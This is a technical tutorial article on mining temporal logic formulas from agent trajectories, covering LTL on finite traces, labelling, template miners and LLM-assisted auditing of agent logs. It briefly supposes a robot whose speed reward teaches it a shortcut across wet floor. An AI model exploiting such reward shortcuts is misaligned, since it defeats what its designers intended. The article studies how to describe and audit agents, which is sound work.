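# Mining temporal logic descriptions of what trained agents do

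## What is a temporal logic description of an agent?

Specification mining automatically infers rules from records of what a system did. The rules are written as state machines or as short formulas in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing the order of events in time. Software researchers developed the technique to recover the unwritten rules that programs follow, and others have since applied it to agents trained with machine learning. A mined rule might be "it never steps on the wet floor" or "a delivery follows every pickup", expressed in a notation precise enough for a computer to check against any recorded run.

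A temporal logic formula of five or six symbols is short enough for a person to understand, question and check. This is useful because an agent in a simulator can produce more runs in an afternoon than anyone will ever watch, and nobody can simply read a rule off the numbers in its neural network. Before asking whether to believe such a formula, one has to know exactly what it claims.

### From a run to a trace

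An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action. A trajectory is a record of what the agent observed and did at each step while running the policy in its environment. For a robot on a simulated grid, this is a list of positions and moves, and for a language-model agent, it is a list of prompts, tool calls and outputs. The steps matter because they can't always be inferred from the end result. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking language models that use tools, gives the example of an agent that answered a question about code in two runs with identical prompts and reached the same final answer through different steps.

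Formulas do not mention raw positions or raw text. They mention propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about a single step. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), for instance, a proposition is a function that takes the state and the action at one step and returns true or false. A labelling function decides which propositions hold at each step, and once it has replaced every step of a trajectory by the set of propositions true there, the result is a trace. (Signal temporal logic, or STL, a relative of the logic below, works on numerical signals directly.)

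Consider a delivery robot with three propositions: p, "picks up a parcel at this step"; d, "delivers a parcel at this step"; and w, "is on wet floor". Two of its runs gave these traces:

- u1 = {p}, {}, {d}
- u2 = {}, {p}, {d}

In u1 the robot picks up a parcel at once and delivers it two steps later. The empty set in the middle does not mean that the robot stood still. It means that none of the three propositions held, and the robot may well have driven down a corridor or bumped into a chair. Whatever has no proposition drops out of the trace, and no formula can bring it back. A second robot, there for comparison, produced one trace:

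- v1 = {p}, {w}, {d}

### The language of the formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of LTL mining, give the grammar in one line. With a for any proposition and φ and ψ for any formulas, it reads:

φ ::= a | not φ | φ or ψ | X φ | φ U ψ

Every proposition is a formula. You can make a larger formula by putting "not" or X in front of one formula, or by putting "or" or U between two. The other operators are abbreviations. "And" and "implies" are defined from "not" and "or" in the usual way, F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for "not F(not φ)".

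LTL originally described executions that go on for ever. Recordings stop, so miners need a version for finite traces (often written LTLf), and the usual reference for it is De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. They number the steps from 0 and fix when a formula is true at step i:

- a proposition is true at step i if it belongs to the set at step i;
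- X φ ("next") is true at step i if there is a step i + 1 and φ is true there;
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, which may be i itself or any later one, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j;
- F φ ("eventually") is true at step i if φ is true at i or at some later step;
- G φ ("always") is true at step i if φ is true at i and at every later step through to the last.

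"Not" and "or" mean what they always mean. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

The present counts as part of the future, so F(p and F d) holds on a trace with the single step {p, d}, where pickup and delivery coincide. To require that the delivery come strictly later, the formula must be F(p and X F d), a pattern that *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* uses for an agent that must visit several places in order. At the last step of any trace, X φ is false for every φ because there is no next step, so X(not w) is false there while not(X w) is true.

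The oddest case is G F d, which on an infinite execution means that deliveries never stop. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, both G F d and F G d mean only that the last step is a delivery. A robot that delivers once, just before the recording stops, satisfies both. Formulas that join "always" and "eventually" through a condition keep a useful meaning. For example, G(p implies F d) still means "whenever the robot picks up a parcel, it delivers one at that step or later".

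LTL on finite traces cannot express some regularities that depend on counting, such as a run having an even number of steps. It also cannot express statements about what an agent could have done but did not, such as "The robot could have taken the dry corridor." De Giacomo and Vardi note, in discussing planning, that linear-time logics describe only the runs that happen.

### Three formulas on three traces

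One evaluates a formula from its innermost parts outwards, finding the truth value of each part at each step. The table shows this for F(p and F d), G(not w) and X(not w). Each cell lists the values at steps 0, 1 and 2, and the first value is the formula's truth value on the whole trace.

| Formula | u1 = {p}, {}, {d} | u2 = {}, {p}, {d} | v1 = {p}, {w}, {d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| F d | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
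| p and F d | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | yes, no, no |
| F(p and F d) | yes, no, no | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no |
| not w | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, no, yes |
| G(not w) | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | no, no, yes |
| X(not w) | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | no, yes, no |

The formula F(p and F d) means "at some point it picks up a parcel and then delivers". All three traces end in a delivery, so F d is true at every step. The part in brackets is therefore true wherever p is, which is at step 0 in u1 and v1 and at step 1 in u2. The outer F requires only one such step, so the formula holds on all three traces and correctly describes both the delivery robot and the other one.

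The formula G(not w), "the robot is never on wet floor", separates the two robots. It holds on u1 and u2, where w never occurs. In v1 the robot is on wet floor at step 1, so the formula is false at step 1 and also at step 0, since step 1 is in the future of step 0.

X(not w) gives the same verdicts as G(not w) on the three recorded traces. Evaluated at step 0, it depends only on step 1, which is dry in u1 and u2 and wet in v1, so the verdicts are yes, yes and no. But the two formulas mean very different things. If the delivery robot ever produced the trace {p}, {}, {w}, {d}, X(not w) would still hold and G(not w) would not. The three recorded traces give no reason to prefer either formula.

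We cannot choose between them by size either. The size of a formula is the number of distinct subformulas it contains, including itself. G(not w) has size three because it contains w, not w and G(not w), and X(not w) has size three for the same reason. F(p and F d) has size five: p, d, F d, (p and F d), and the whole formula. Repeated subformulas count once, so (F d) and X(F d) has size four, although its syntax tree has six nodes. Conventions differ a little. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, count a negated proposition as a single unit, which gives G(not w) size two.

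Formula size matters in mining because the task is trivial without a limit on it. As Neider and Gavran (2018) show in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, a miner can find the first step at which each trace of one group differs from each trace of the other, write each difference with as many X's as it takes, and combine the results. For the robots this yields "(not p) or X(not w)", which means that the run does not begin with a pickup, or its second step is dry. The formula has size six, holds on u1 and u2, and fails on v1. But it only lists accidental differences, and Neider and Gavran rightly call this overfitting.

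### From specification to description

Temporal logic is much older than efforts to mine it from the behavior of trained agents. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) wanted to prove programs correct, including those that are not supposed to halt, such as operating systems. For a program that halts, correctness can be a relation between input and output. An operating system has no final output, so its correctness depends on how it behaves over time. For example, it must answer every request and never let two processes enter a critical section together. Pnueli reduced the prevailing notions of correctness to invariance (something holds throughout) and eventuality (one thing always leads to another later), and expressed them with the operators G and F, which he borrowed from philosophers' tense logic. He listed "robot driving programs" among the framework's possible subjects, though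 all his examples were ordinary software.

Programmers were reluctant to write the formulas themselves. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed inferring the rules from running programs instead. Their tool recorded a program's calls to a software library and split the record into small groups of calls that depend on one another, such as everything done with one network connection. A learning algorithm then fitted a probabilistic state machine to the groups, and a further step removed rarely used transitions. This left a state machine, rather than an LTL formula, for a person to inspect. Current miners such as Scarlet and Bolt do produce formulas for finite traces, and *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) cites them as evidence that the approach is feasible.

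The method rested on the observation that, in software, "common behavior is often correct behavior". A program in use has usually passed some tests, and its programmers had a protocol in mind when they wrote it. Bugs are therefore exceptions, and a rule that summarises the frequent patterns can serve as a specification, a statement of what programs ought to do. This assumption was unreliable even for software. Ammons and colleagues tried to recover a rule about cut-and-paste from 16 programs for the X11 windowing system, where a manual stated the rule in English. Five of the programs broke it: two had bugs, and three were using the mechanism harmlessly for another purpose. The miner failed to find the rule with all the programs in the training set, but succeeded after an expert went through the traces that did not fit and removed the offending ones.

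The assumption has very little support for a trained agent, because no programmer wrote the policy with a protocol in mind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so an unwanted shortcut that earns reward will become common. Suppose the delivery robot's training had rewarded speed, and the fastest route crossed the wet floor. Then F w would hold in nearly every run. A miner would report it with strong statistical support, and anyone who took it for a specification would have made the fault a requirement.

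A formula mined from a trained agent is therefore a description, a claim about what the agent does. Whether the agent should do it is a separate question for people to settle. A specification and a description can be written identically, as G(not w) for example, but a run that violates the formula means something different in each case. A wet-floor run shows that the robot is at fault if G(not w) is a specification, and that the formula is false if it is a description. Much of the current work on language-model agents uses formulas as specifications. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying such agents, and *AgentLTL* uses it to measure and enforce compliance with procedures.

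Miners sort their examples into positive traces, on which the formula must hold, and negative traces, on which it must not. When the formula is meant to describe an agent, the positive traces come from that agent and the negative traces come from a comparison set, the runs of some other agent or baseline. These terms can mislead because they were first used for a different purpose, and Neider and Roy equate them with desired and undesired behaviour. In a description they don't imply that judgement, and the other agent or baseline may be better behaved than the agent under study.

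### What a description has to achieve

Mined formulas belong to behavioural interpretability, which Barez and colleagues define as studying a model through its inputs and outputs on a finite test set, treating the model itself as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability examines how the model's activations and weights produce its behaviour. Two networks with identical behaviour can compute it in different ways. One robot may keep off wet floor because its network detects the shine of water, another because it has memorised a route that happens to be dry. G(not w) is true of both as long as the memorised route stays dry. Behavioural methods require few resources, and the oddities they reveal can help researchers decide where to look inside a network, but a formula learned from traces gives no evidence about which mechanism the network uses.

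Within those bounds, a description still has to pass three tests. First, it must be true of the policy, not just of the recorded runs. The traces u1 and u2 are compatible with G(not w), but they are equally compatible with a robot that crosses wet floor whenever a door is shut. If the environment or the policy is random, a formula may hold on most runs and fail on some, so an accurate description has to state a probability. Roy and colleagues give an example from a simulated office where an agent fetches coffee across a slippery patch. Their description says that with probability at least 0.9 the agent gets the coffee and then reaches the office, and that with probability at least 0.9 it never touches the decoration.

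A description must be informative as well as true. The formula "true" holds on every trace of every agent, and Neider and Roy observe that it is the smallest formula that fits when a miner has only positive traces. F(p and F d) is more informative because it rules out a robot that never delivers. But it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the delivery robot differs from the one that produced v1. How informative a formula is depends on which alternatives the reader has in mind.

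Finally, the person who reads the formula has to understand it. The field has long relied on short formulas for this. Neider and Gavran search for the smallest formula because they believe small formulas are easier for humans to comprehend, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Size is at best a rough guide to how easy a formula is to understand. X(not w) and G(not w) have the same size, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the first, which describes a single step, for a statement about the whole run.

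## How do raw trajectories become events that a formula can mention?

In the simplest case, the labelling function that turns a trajectory into a trace uses only the state before an action, the action itself and the state after it, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's example, an agent in a gridded office steps left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6). The function looks up the new cell, finds a coffee machine there and returns {coffee}. Text often needs more context. Whether a customer-service agent has confirmed a payment, for example, may depend on what the customer wrote three messages earlier, so *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the labelling function the whole history of inputs and outputs up to the current step.

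Someone has to choose the propositions before mining starts. The miner works only on traces labelled with those propositions, so the formulas it produces can only combine those propositions.

### Behaviour without a name

Suppose the delivery robot has a habit that nobody thought to label. On some runs it drops the parcel in the corridor and pushes it along the floor to the recipient. Here are two of its runs, step by step:

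- picks up the parcel; drives down the corridor with it; delivers it
- picks up the parcel; drops it and pushes it along; delivers it

With the propositions p (picks up), d (delivers) and w (on wet floor), both runs give the trace {p}, {}, {d}. The truth of an LTL formula depends only on which propositions hold at which steps, so every formula has the same truth value on both. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, call such traces propositionally indistinguishable. If one is a positive trace and the other a negative trace, no LTL formula over those propositions can separate the positive traces from the negative ones.

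Adding a proposition f, "the parcel falls at this step", solves the problem. The second run becomes {p}, {f}, {d}, so G(not f) is true of the first run but not the second. But we can compute f only if the trajectories were saved and include the parcel's position. If the log holds only the robot's coordinates, no labelling function can recover the fall.

A program can detect when a positive and a negative trace are identical. Ho and colleagues search for such pairs in logs that also record the time between events. In one of their examples, a scheduler finishes a job 3.5 time units after its release in one run and 12.5 units after it in another, well past the deadline. Without the times, both runs read "released, completed". Ho and colleagues look for a delay that is below some whole number in one trace and above it in the other, and turn the difference into a new proposition. Here the proposition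 could be "the job's release was at most 4 time units ago", which is true at completion in the first run and false in the second. An ordinary LTL miner can then use it to distinguish the traces. This works because the log already contains the delays. It doesn't contain the parcel's fall, so someone must first suspect that parcels fall before adding a proposition for it.

Usually no collision reveals the problem. A miner stops once it finds that G(not w) separates the delivery robot from the comparison robot, and its output contains no sign of the dropped parcels.

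### Labels written by hand

The easiest labels to define are thresholds on state variables. For example, "near the door" might mean that the robot is less than one metre from the door. If a robot always halts 1.1 metres away, the formula "never near the door" will be correct but misleading. In richer environments, people write longer programs to extract features, such as the one for the strategy game StarCraft II in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022).

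Agents that use software tools leave more convenient records, because each tool call has a name and arguments. *AgentLTL* takes its propositions directly from these calls, such as whether the agent called the search tool with a particular query. To check whether an answer rests on evidence, it uses pattern matching to extract identifiers, file paths and numbers from the answer, then looks for each one in the tools' outputs. The same log always gives the same labels. However, a search call doesn't show whether the agent used the results.

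Some hand-written labels cover many steps. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines a "search loop" as at least ten consecutive searches or file reads with no file written and no validation command in between. With this label, the short formula G(not loop) makes a claim about stretches of ten steps or more, but most of its content is in the labelling function, which isn't visible in the formula. The size of a formula is therefore a poor measure of its complexity unless the definitions of its propositions are given with it.

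Other systems derive the event vocabulary from the logs. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) looks for a set of events that compresses the traces well, and *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group raw steps into abstract ones.

### Discovering the functions behind the data

*Mining Beyond the Bools* has the miner do part of the labelling, because much of what agents do involves numbers, while LTL has only true and false. A crude workaround is to make each binary digit of each number a proposition. The paper tests this on Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The results include "eventually bit 1 of x is true", which fits the traces but is useless to a reader.

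The paper uses temporal stream logic instead. In place of bare propositions, this logic has two kinds of basic statement. An update such as [x ← x + 1] means that the next value of x is its present value plus one. A predicate such as x = goal_x compares present values. The operators G, F, X and U then combine these statements as they do in LTL. Equality and order come with the integers, so the predicates need no discovering, but the updates do. The miner finds them as follows:

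1. For each variable at each step, a program-synthesis solver looks for a function that produces the new value from the old ones. Given only that 1 became 2, it might propose x − x + 2, which always yields 2.
2. The miner tries to explain several changes with one function. Since x + 1 accounts for both "1 became 2" and "2 became 3", it displaces the odd proposal.
3. If more than one update still fits a given step, the miner picks the one that fits most often across all the traces.
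4. Every step now has a set of statements that hold there, and the miner Bolt treats them as ordinary propositions.

When the experimenters altered a game so that moving right set x to 2x + 1 and moving up set y to y + 2, the procedure recovered both functions.

To test the formulas, the researchers mined one for what the player must eventually reach and one for what it must always avoid. A synthesis tool then built a program that satisfies both, and the program played the game. With only four Frozen Lake traces, the mined safety rule was "never move up", which separated the two successes from the two failures, and the program walked down into a hole. Adding that failure to the data produced a rule about two of the three holes, and adding one more fall produced the correct rule. With 24 traces, half of them successes, the programs won on all 50 test boards, including boards with the holes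 in new places. The best imitation learners, which copy actions from examples, won 42 games after 1,000 demonstrations on varied boards. The mined rule did better because it compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, wherever they are.

In Cliff Walking, where the player must go round a cliff, the miner learned a rule about the bottom row instead of the cliff. It had trained on a single board whose cliff was one row high, so "in the bottom row" and "on the cliff" were nearly equivalent in the traces. On test boards with cliffs of up to three rows, the program won 17 of 50 games. After training on boards of different shapes, it won all 50. In the card game Blackjack, the experimenters had to supply the number 17, the total at which a player should stop drawing cards, because the miner compares variables only with one another.

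These are good results, but they concern the rules of games. The successful grid-world traces came from a search algorithm with random detours, not from trained agents, so the experiments don't show whether the method would capture a policy's habits. The log also listed the coordinates of every hole, and the miner can discover functions but not variables missing from the log.

### Language models as labellers

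A chat log has no variable for whether an agent greeted a customer warmly, but a person can decide, or a language model can read each step and answer yes or no. How well this works depends heavily on the proposition.

Raw agreement between labellers is a poor measure of reliability, because two labellers who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models labelling the same agent traces agreed 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who marked errors in saved trajectories agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 75%. A language model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each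 other (88.0%, kappa 0.54).

Labels tend to agree less when the categories are vaguer. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a model's labels with one person's on 56 steps. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model marked reasoning in 18 steps, and the person marked it in 8. The sample is small, but the order is plausible because retrieval usually leaves a visible action and reasoning may not.

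A language model that can label single steps could also read the whole log and judge whether the agent broke a rule. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with one in which a language model supplies the labels and a conventional program handles the temporal reasoning.

The program uses LTL progression. After each step it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy:

- a proposition becomes true or false, depending on the labels;
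- X φ becomes φ;
- F φ becomes "φ rewritten, or F φ";
- G φ becomes "φ rewritten, and G φ";
- φ U ψ becomes "ψ rewritten, or both φ rewritten and φ U ψ".

The program leaves "not", "and" and "or" in place and rewrites the formulas they apply to. The table shows how two formulas change over v1, the trace of the comparison robot.

| Step | Labels | F(p and X F d) becomes | G(not w) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
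| 0 | {p} | F d | G(not w) |
| 1 | {w} | F d | false |
| 2 | {d} | true | false |

At step 0, the program rewrites F(p and X F d) as "F d, or F(p and X F d)". Any run that satisfies the longer part also satisfies F d, so this simplifies to F d, which means the pickup has happened and only a delivery is missing. G(not w) becomes false at step 1 and stays false. If the recording ended with F d still outstanding, the program would report the formula as undecided, whereas the finite-trace semantics would make it false. For audits, the program restarts a formula after each verdict to catch repeated violations, and it keeps the steps that changed the formula as evidence. Alamdari and colleagues prove that its verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always right if the labels are perfect.

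The method was tested on logs from language-model agents in three text environments: planning truck deliveries, cooking a meal and doing a science experiment. The agents were told to obey rules such as delivering package 3 before package 2, or examining any item in the step after taking it. The auditors had to find every violation. Some judges received only the rules in English, some also received examples, and some also received examples with the correct labels for every step. The score was F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that are reported.

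Labelling followed by progression scored highest throughout, and small labelling models used this way beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, so their difficulty lay largely in tracking the rules over time, not just in recognising events. The design favours the method in one respect, because the answer key came from the same progression program run on perfect labels. Where a formula and its English rule differ in meaning, a judge that applies the English rule correctly can be marked wrong. For simple ordering rules, the difference is probably small.

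A controlled experiment isolated the temporal part. Alamdari and colleagues generated random sequences of sentences such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", which make labelling trivial, and asked models whether a whole sequence satisfied a rule. The simple rule was F(A and X F B), "A happens, and B happens later". The complex rule was a branching tree of such requirements with 16 possible paths. They varied three things:

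- **Distance.** The gap between the relevant events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to slip at a gap of about 10 and fell to near chance, while frontier models stayed accurate. On the complex rule frontier models declined too.
- **Number of constraints.** The models judged between 1 and 20 rules at once. Accuracy fell as rules were added, for smaller models on simple rules and for frontier models on complex ones.
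- **Number of propositions.** Extra objects in each sentence served as distractors. Again the smaller models declined on the simple rule, and the frontier models only on the complex one.

Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help. The audit's judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and stronger models have appeared since, so the points at which accuracy falls have probably moved. The judges also had no tools. A judge that can write and run code could carry out the progression in code, which would be the same division of labour.

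### How a wrong label becomes a wrong formula

The guarantee for progression assumes perfect labels, but the models in the audit made labelling errors. Regardless of size, every model had an accuracy of 0.98 or 0.99 in the science environment but only 0.77 to 0.79 in the truck environment. The truck accuracy is too low to justify calling language models highly effective labellers, as Alamdari and colleagues do.

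Even a small labeling error rate makes a wrong label likely in a long trace. If each step independently has probability e of a wrong label, a trace of n steps contains at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 2% and n = 50, this is about 64%.

The effect of a wrong label depends on the formula. Suppose the delivery robot never touches wet floor, but the labelling function wrongly reports w on 2% of steps. Then G(not w) fails on about 64% of the robot's 50-step traces, so a miner that requires a perfect fit will reject a true description and have to find another formula that fits the false labels. Wrong labels can also hide violations. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes a factory rule against packaging an item before its inspection is complete, and shows how misread images can make a violating sequence appear compliant.

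Sensor errors matter most when the event is rare. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the agent's cell has a coffee machine. Only 2 of the grid's 108 cells have one. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability of a correct detection is 0.99 × 2/108 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.01 × 106/108, so the sensor is right only about 65% of the time when it fires. The same arithmetic applies to detecting the rare dangerous acts that an auditor most wants to find.

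One response is to accept formulas that misclassify some traces. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) describes algorithms that look for a formula classifying at least a chosen share of the traces correctly. This suits a sample in which a few traces have ended up in the wrong group, but it suits step-level errors less well. In the wet-floor example, if half the sample comes from a comparison robot that does cross wet floor in every run, G(not w) misclassifies about 32% of all the traces. Allowing that much error would also let many false formulas pass.

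Parac and colleagues keep the uncertainty in the trace by listing the probability of each proposition at each step. Their method draws several definite traces from these probabilities, then learns a finite-state machine for the agent's task, with a smaller penalty for failing to fit less certain examples. The learner may drop a real but infrequent behaviour because it can look like noise. They partly compensate by generating extra examples from the machine learned so far, but these can only preserve behaviour that the machine already contains.

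Their method also assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor reading. But a language model that misinterprets a phrase will probably do so in every run where the phrase occurs. Such errors may affect fewer traces than the 64% figure suggests, but they are harder to detect because they are perfectly regular, so a miner may report them as a rule of the agent's behaviour.

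## What rules can be found from the agent's own runs alone?

Often the only runs available are the agent's own. The smallest formula that fits them is then always "true", which is why Roy, Gaglione and colleagues call the problem ill-posed in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022).

Asking for the most specific formula instead does not help, because that formula allows only the recorded traces. For the delivery robot it would be "either u1 or u2, step for step", which would be false the first time the robot picked up a parcel at its third step. Nothing in the traces determines where to stop between this list and "true". More traces would not solve the problem, because Gold proved in 1967 that no procedure can be sure of eventually identifying the right formula from positive examples alone. Any method that works from the agent's own runs therefore needs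 a preference among formulas that does not come from the data.

### Filling in templates

The oldest such preference is for rules of a familiar shape. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected over 500 specifications and found that most were instances of a set of patterns they had proposed earlier. Among them, with a and b as blanks, are:

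- absence, G(not a): a never happens;
- existence, F a: a happens at some point;
- universality, G a: a holds throughout;
- response, G(a implies F b): whenever a happens, b happens then or later.

Variants restrict a pattern to part of a run. G(a implies G(not b)), for instance, forbids b only from the first a onwards.

A template miner takes one of these shapes and tries everything in the blanks. Lemieux and Beschastnikh, in *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*, describe a tool that comes with 67 templates and accepts any other LTL formula with blanks. It works as follows:

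1. Texada reads the log and collects the distinct events in it.
2. It parses the template into a tree of operators.
3. It fills the blanks with every combination of events, normally using a different event for each blank.
4. It checks each resulting formula on the traces.
5. It prints the formulas that reach the user's thresholds for support and confidence.

The thresholds depend on support potential, support and confidence. The support potential is the number of steps at which the formula could have failed, and the support is the number of those steps at which it did not. Confidence is support divided by support potential. For a response rule, the support potential is the number of times a occurs, and the support is the number of those occurrences that are followed by at least one b.

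The response template has six instances over the propositions p (picks up), d (delivers) and w (on wet floor). The table shows their combined results on the runs u1 = {p}, {}, {d} and u2 = {}, {p}, {d}.

| Formula | Support potential | Support | Confidence | Holds on both traces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(p implies F d) | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| G(p implies F w) | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| G(d implies F p) | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |
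| G(d implies F w) | 2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| G(w implies F d) | 0 | 0 | undefined | yes |
| G(w implies F p) | 0 | 0 | undefined | yes |

Only G(p implies F d) has supporting evidence, as the robot made two pickups and a delivery after each. The last two formulas hold because the robot was never on wet floor.

Checking the candidate rules takes little compute. Twenty propositions give 380 response rules, and a template with three blanks gives 6,840 formulas. Texada answered each query in under a tenth of a second on a log of 87 traces and 8,211 events from a program that uses a stack, a store from which the last item added is the first removed. Interpreting the mined rules is harder. One rule was that a removal had come before every addition, which looks like a bug, since nothing can be removed from an empty stack. Another was that a check for emptiness came immediately after every removal. Lemieux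 and Beschastnikh inferred that the removal function runs this check itself to guard against the error. They concede that Texada was useful here because they knew which rules they were looking for, which someone studying a trained agent usually doesn't.

Requiring a rule to fit every run also discards real regularities that a few runs break. Yang, Evans and colleagues addressed this in *Perracotta* (2006) for one template, strict alternation of two events. Their tool cuts a sequence into pieces, each made of one or more occurrences of the first event followed by one or more of the second. It then reports the satisfaction rate, which is the share of pieces that contain exactly one of each. The sequence p, d, p, d, p, p, d has the pieces "p, d", "p, d" and "p, p, d", so its rate is two thirds. The user sets a threshold and sees only the event pairs whose rate is above it. The method found 56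 interesting rules about the Windows kernel, and checking the kernel's code against them exposed a previously unknown bug.

The exceptions to a rule may be the most important thing to know about a trained agent. Suppose that in one of fifteen pieces of trace, a robot picks up a second parcel before delivering the first. A miner with a threshold of 0.9 still reports that pickups and deliveries alternate, because the rule holds in 14 of the 15 pieces, a rate of 0.93. The reader needs to see that rate next to the rule, and preferably the runs that broke it.

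### Rules that hold because nothing happened

G(w implies F d) is true of u1 and u2 only because w never occurs in either trace, which is called vacuous satisfaction. In English the formula becomes "whenever the robot crosses wet floor, it still makes its delivery", and most people would take this to mean that the robot sometimes crosses wet floor. G(w implies G(not d)), "once on wet floor, it never delivers again", is also true of both traces. The two rules seem to contradict each other, but both follow from G(not w), which is shorter and is the real finding.

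Texada would not produce this example from u1 and u2, because it fills blanks only with events from the log, and w is not one of them. A miner with a fixed list of propositions would produce it, and so would Texada if another trace in the log contained w and a later delivery. Texada's default minimum support is zero, which allows vacuous results, but an option raises the minimum to one.

A minimum support of one removes rules that were never tested in the runs, but keeps rules that were tested only once or twice. *General LTL Specification Mining*, by Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, illustrates its tool with a small login log. The tool mines the rule "authorisation eventually follows every guest login" from this log, which contains only two guest logins. The rule's confidence is 1, the same as if it had held for two thousand guest logins, so confidence means little without the support beside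 it.

### The strongest formula of a given size

Roy and colleagues prefer logically stronger formulas instead of relying on a stock of templates. One formula is strictly stronger than another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the reverse. Given a size limit n, their miner looks for a formula of size at most n that fits all the positive traces, such that no strictly stronger formula within the limit also fits them. The strength requirement rules out "true" whenever a stronger formula within the limit fits, and the size limit rules out a formula that simply lists the recorded traces.

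The search manufactures its own negative traces. It starts with "true" as the current formula and an empty set of negatives, and then repeats these steps:

1. A constraint solver proposes a formula of size at most n that holds on every positive trace and on none of the negatives.
2. If the proposal is strictly stronger than the current formula, it takes over. The algorithm constructs a trace that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, and adds it to the negatives.
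3. If the proposal is equivalent to the current formula, the algorithm puts it on a list of formulas not to propose again.
4. Otherwise the proposal allows some trace that the current formula forbids. The algorithm adds such a trace to the negatives and keeps the current formula.

The algorithm returns the current formula when the solver finds no further candidates. It cannot miss a stronger formula, because each trace it adds violates the formula it keeps, and any stronger formula also rejects that trace.

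With a limit of three, the search on u1 and u2 could go as follows. The solver first proposes F d, which is stronger than "true" and replaces it. The one-step trace {}, which has no delivery, becomes a negative. The solver next proposes G F d, "the last step is a delivery", which is stronger than F d and replaces it. The trace {d}, {} becomes another negative. Later the solver proposes X X d, "there is a delivery at the third step". The algorithm discards X X d because it allows the trace {}, {}, {d}, {}, which G F d forbids. After a few more failures of this kind, the search ends with G F d.

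The search could have ended with X X d if the solver had proposed it earlier. G(not w) is another valid answer of the same size. None of the three formulas is stronger than the others, and Roy and colleagues' algorithm returns just one. Two of them are doubtful as descriptions of the robot. "The last step is a delivery" may only reflect when somebody stopped recording, and "a delivery at the third step" is probably a coincidence of two short runs. The negative traces don't guard against this, because the algorithm made them up to compare formulas and the robot might still produce any of them. Preferring stronger formulas means preferring ones that forbid more, and each thing a formula forbids is another way it can be false of the policy.

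Roy and colleagues tested two versions of the search on 12 formulas based on the Dwyer patterns. For each formula, they generated 10,000 traces of ten steps and tried to learn a formula from them, with a size limit of ten and a time limit of 1,000 seconds. The version above learned a formula at least as strict as the original in three cases. The second version, in which the solver searches for a stronger formula and a distinguishing trace together, did so in five and ran nearly three times as fast. In the other cases, the learned formula permitted some trace that the original forbids.

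Mining the flights of a simulated drone also produced the rule G(yaw implies roll), which means that a change in the drone's heading always comes with a change in its sideways tilt. This could be a habit of the controller, or it could equally be how this kind of aircraft turns, in which case the rule would hold for any controller. The flights alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they contain no information about what another controller would have done.

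### How surprising is the formula?

*Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) starts from a baseline, a probability distribution over runs that represents what the reader already believes, and looks for the formula that would change those beliefs most. The baseline can be a model of past behaviour or an agent that acts at random.

Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest version of the score. Let P be the probability that a baseline run satisfies the formula φ. A reader who believes the baseline and then learns that φ is true sets the probability of each run that violates φ to zero. The probabilities of the remaining runs add up to P, so the reader divides each by P to make them add up to 1.

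The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, which is the average, under the new beliefs, of log(new probability / old probability). Every surviving run has the same ratio, 1/P. The average is therefore log(1/P), and

gain = −log P.

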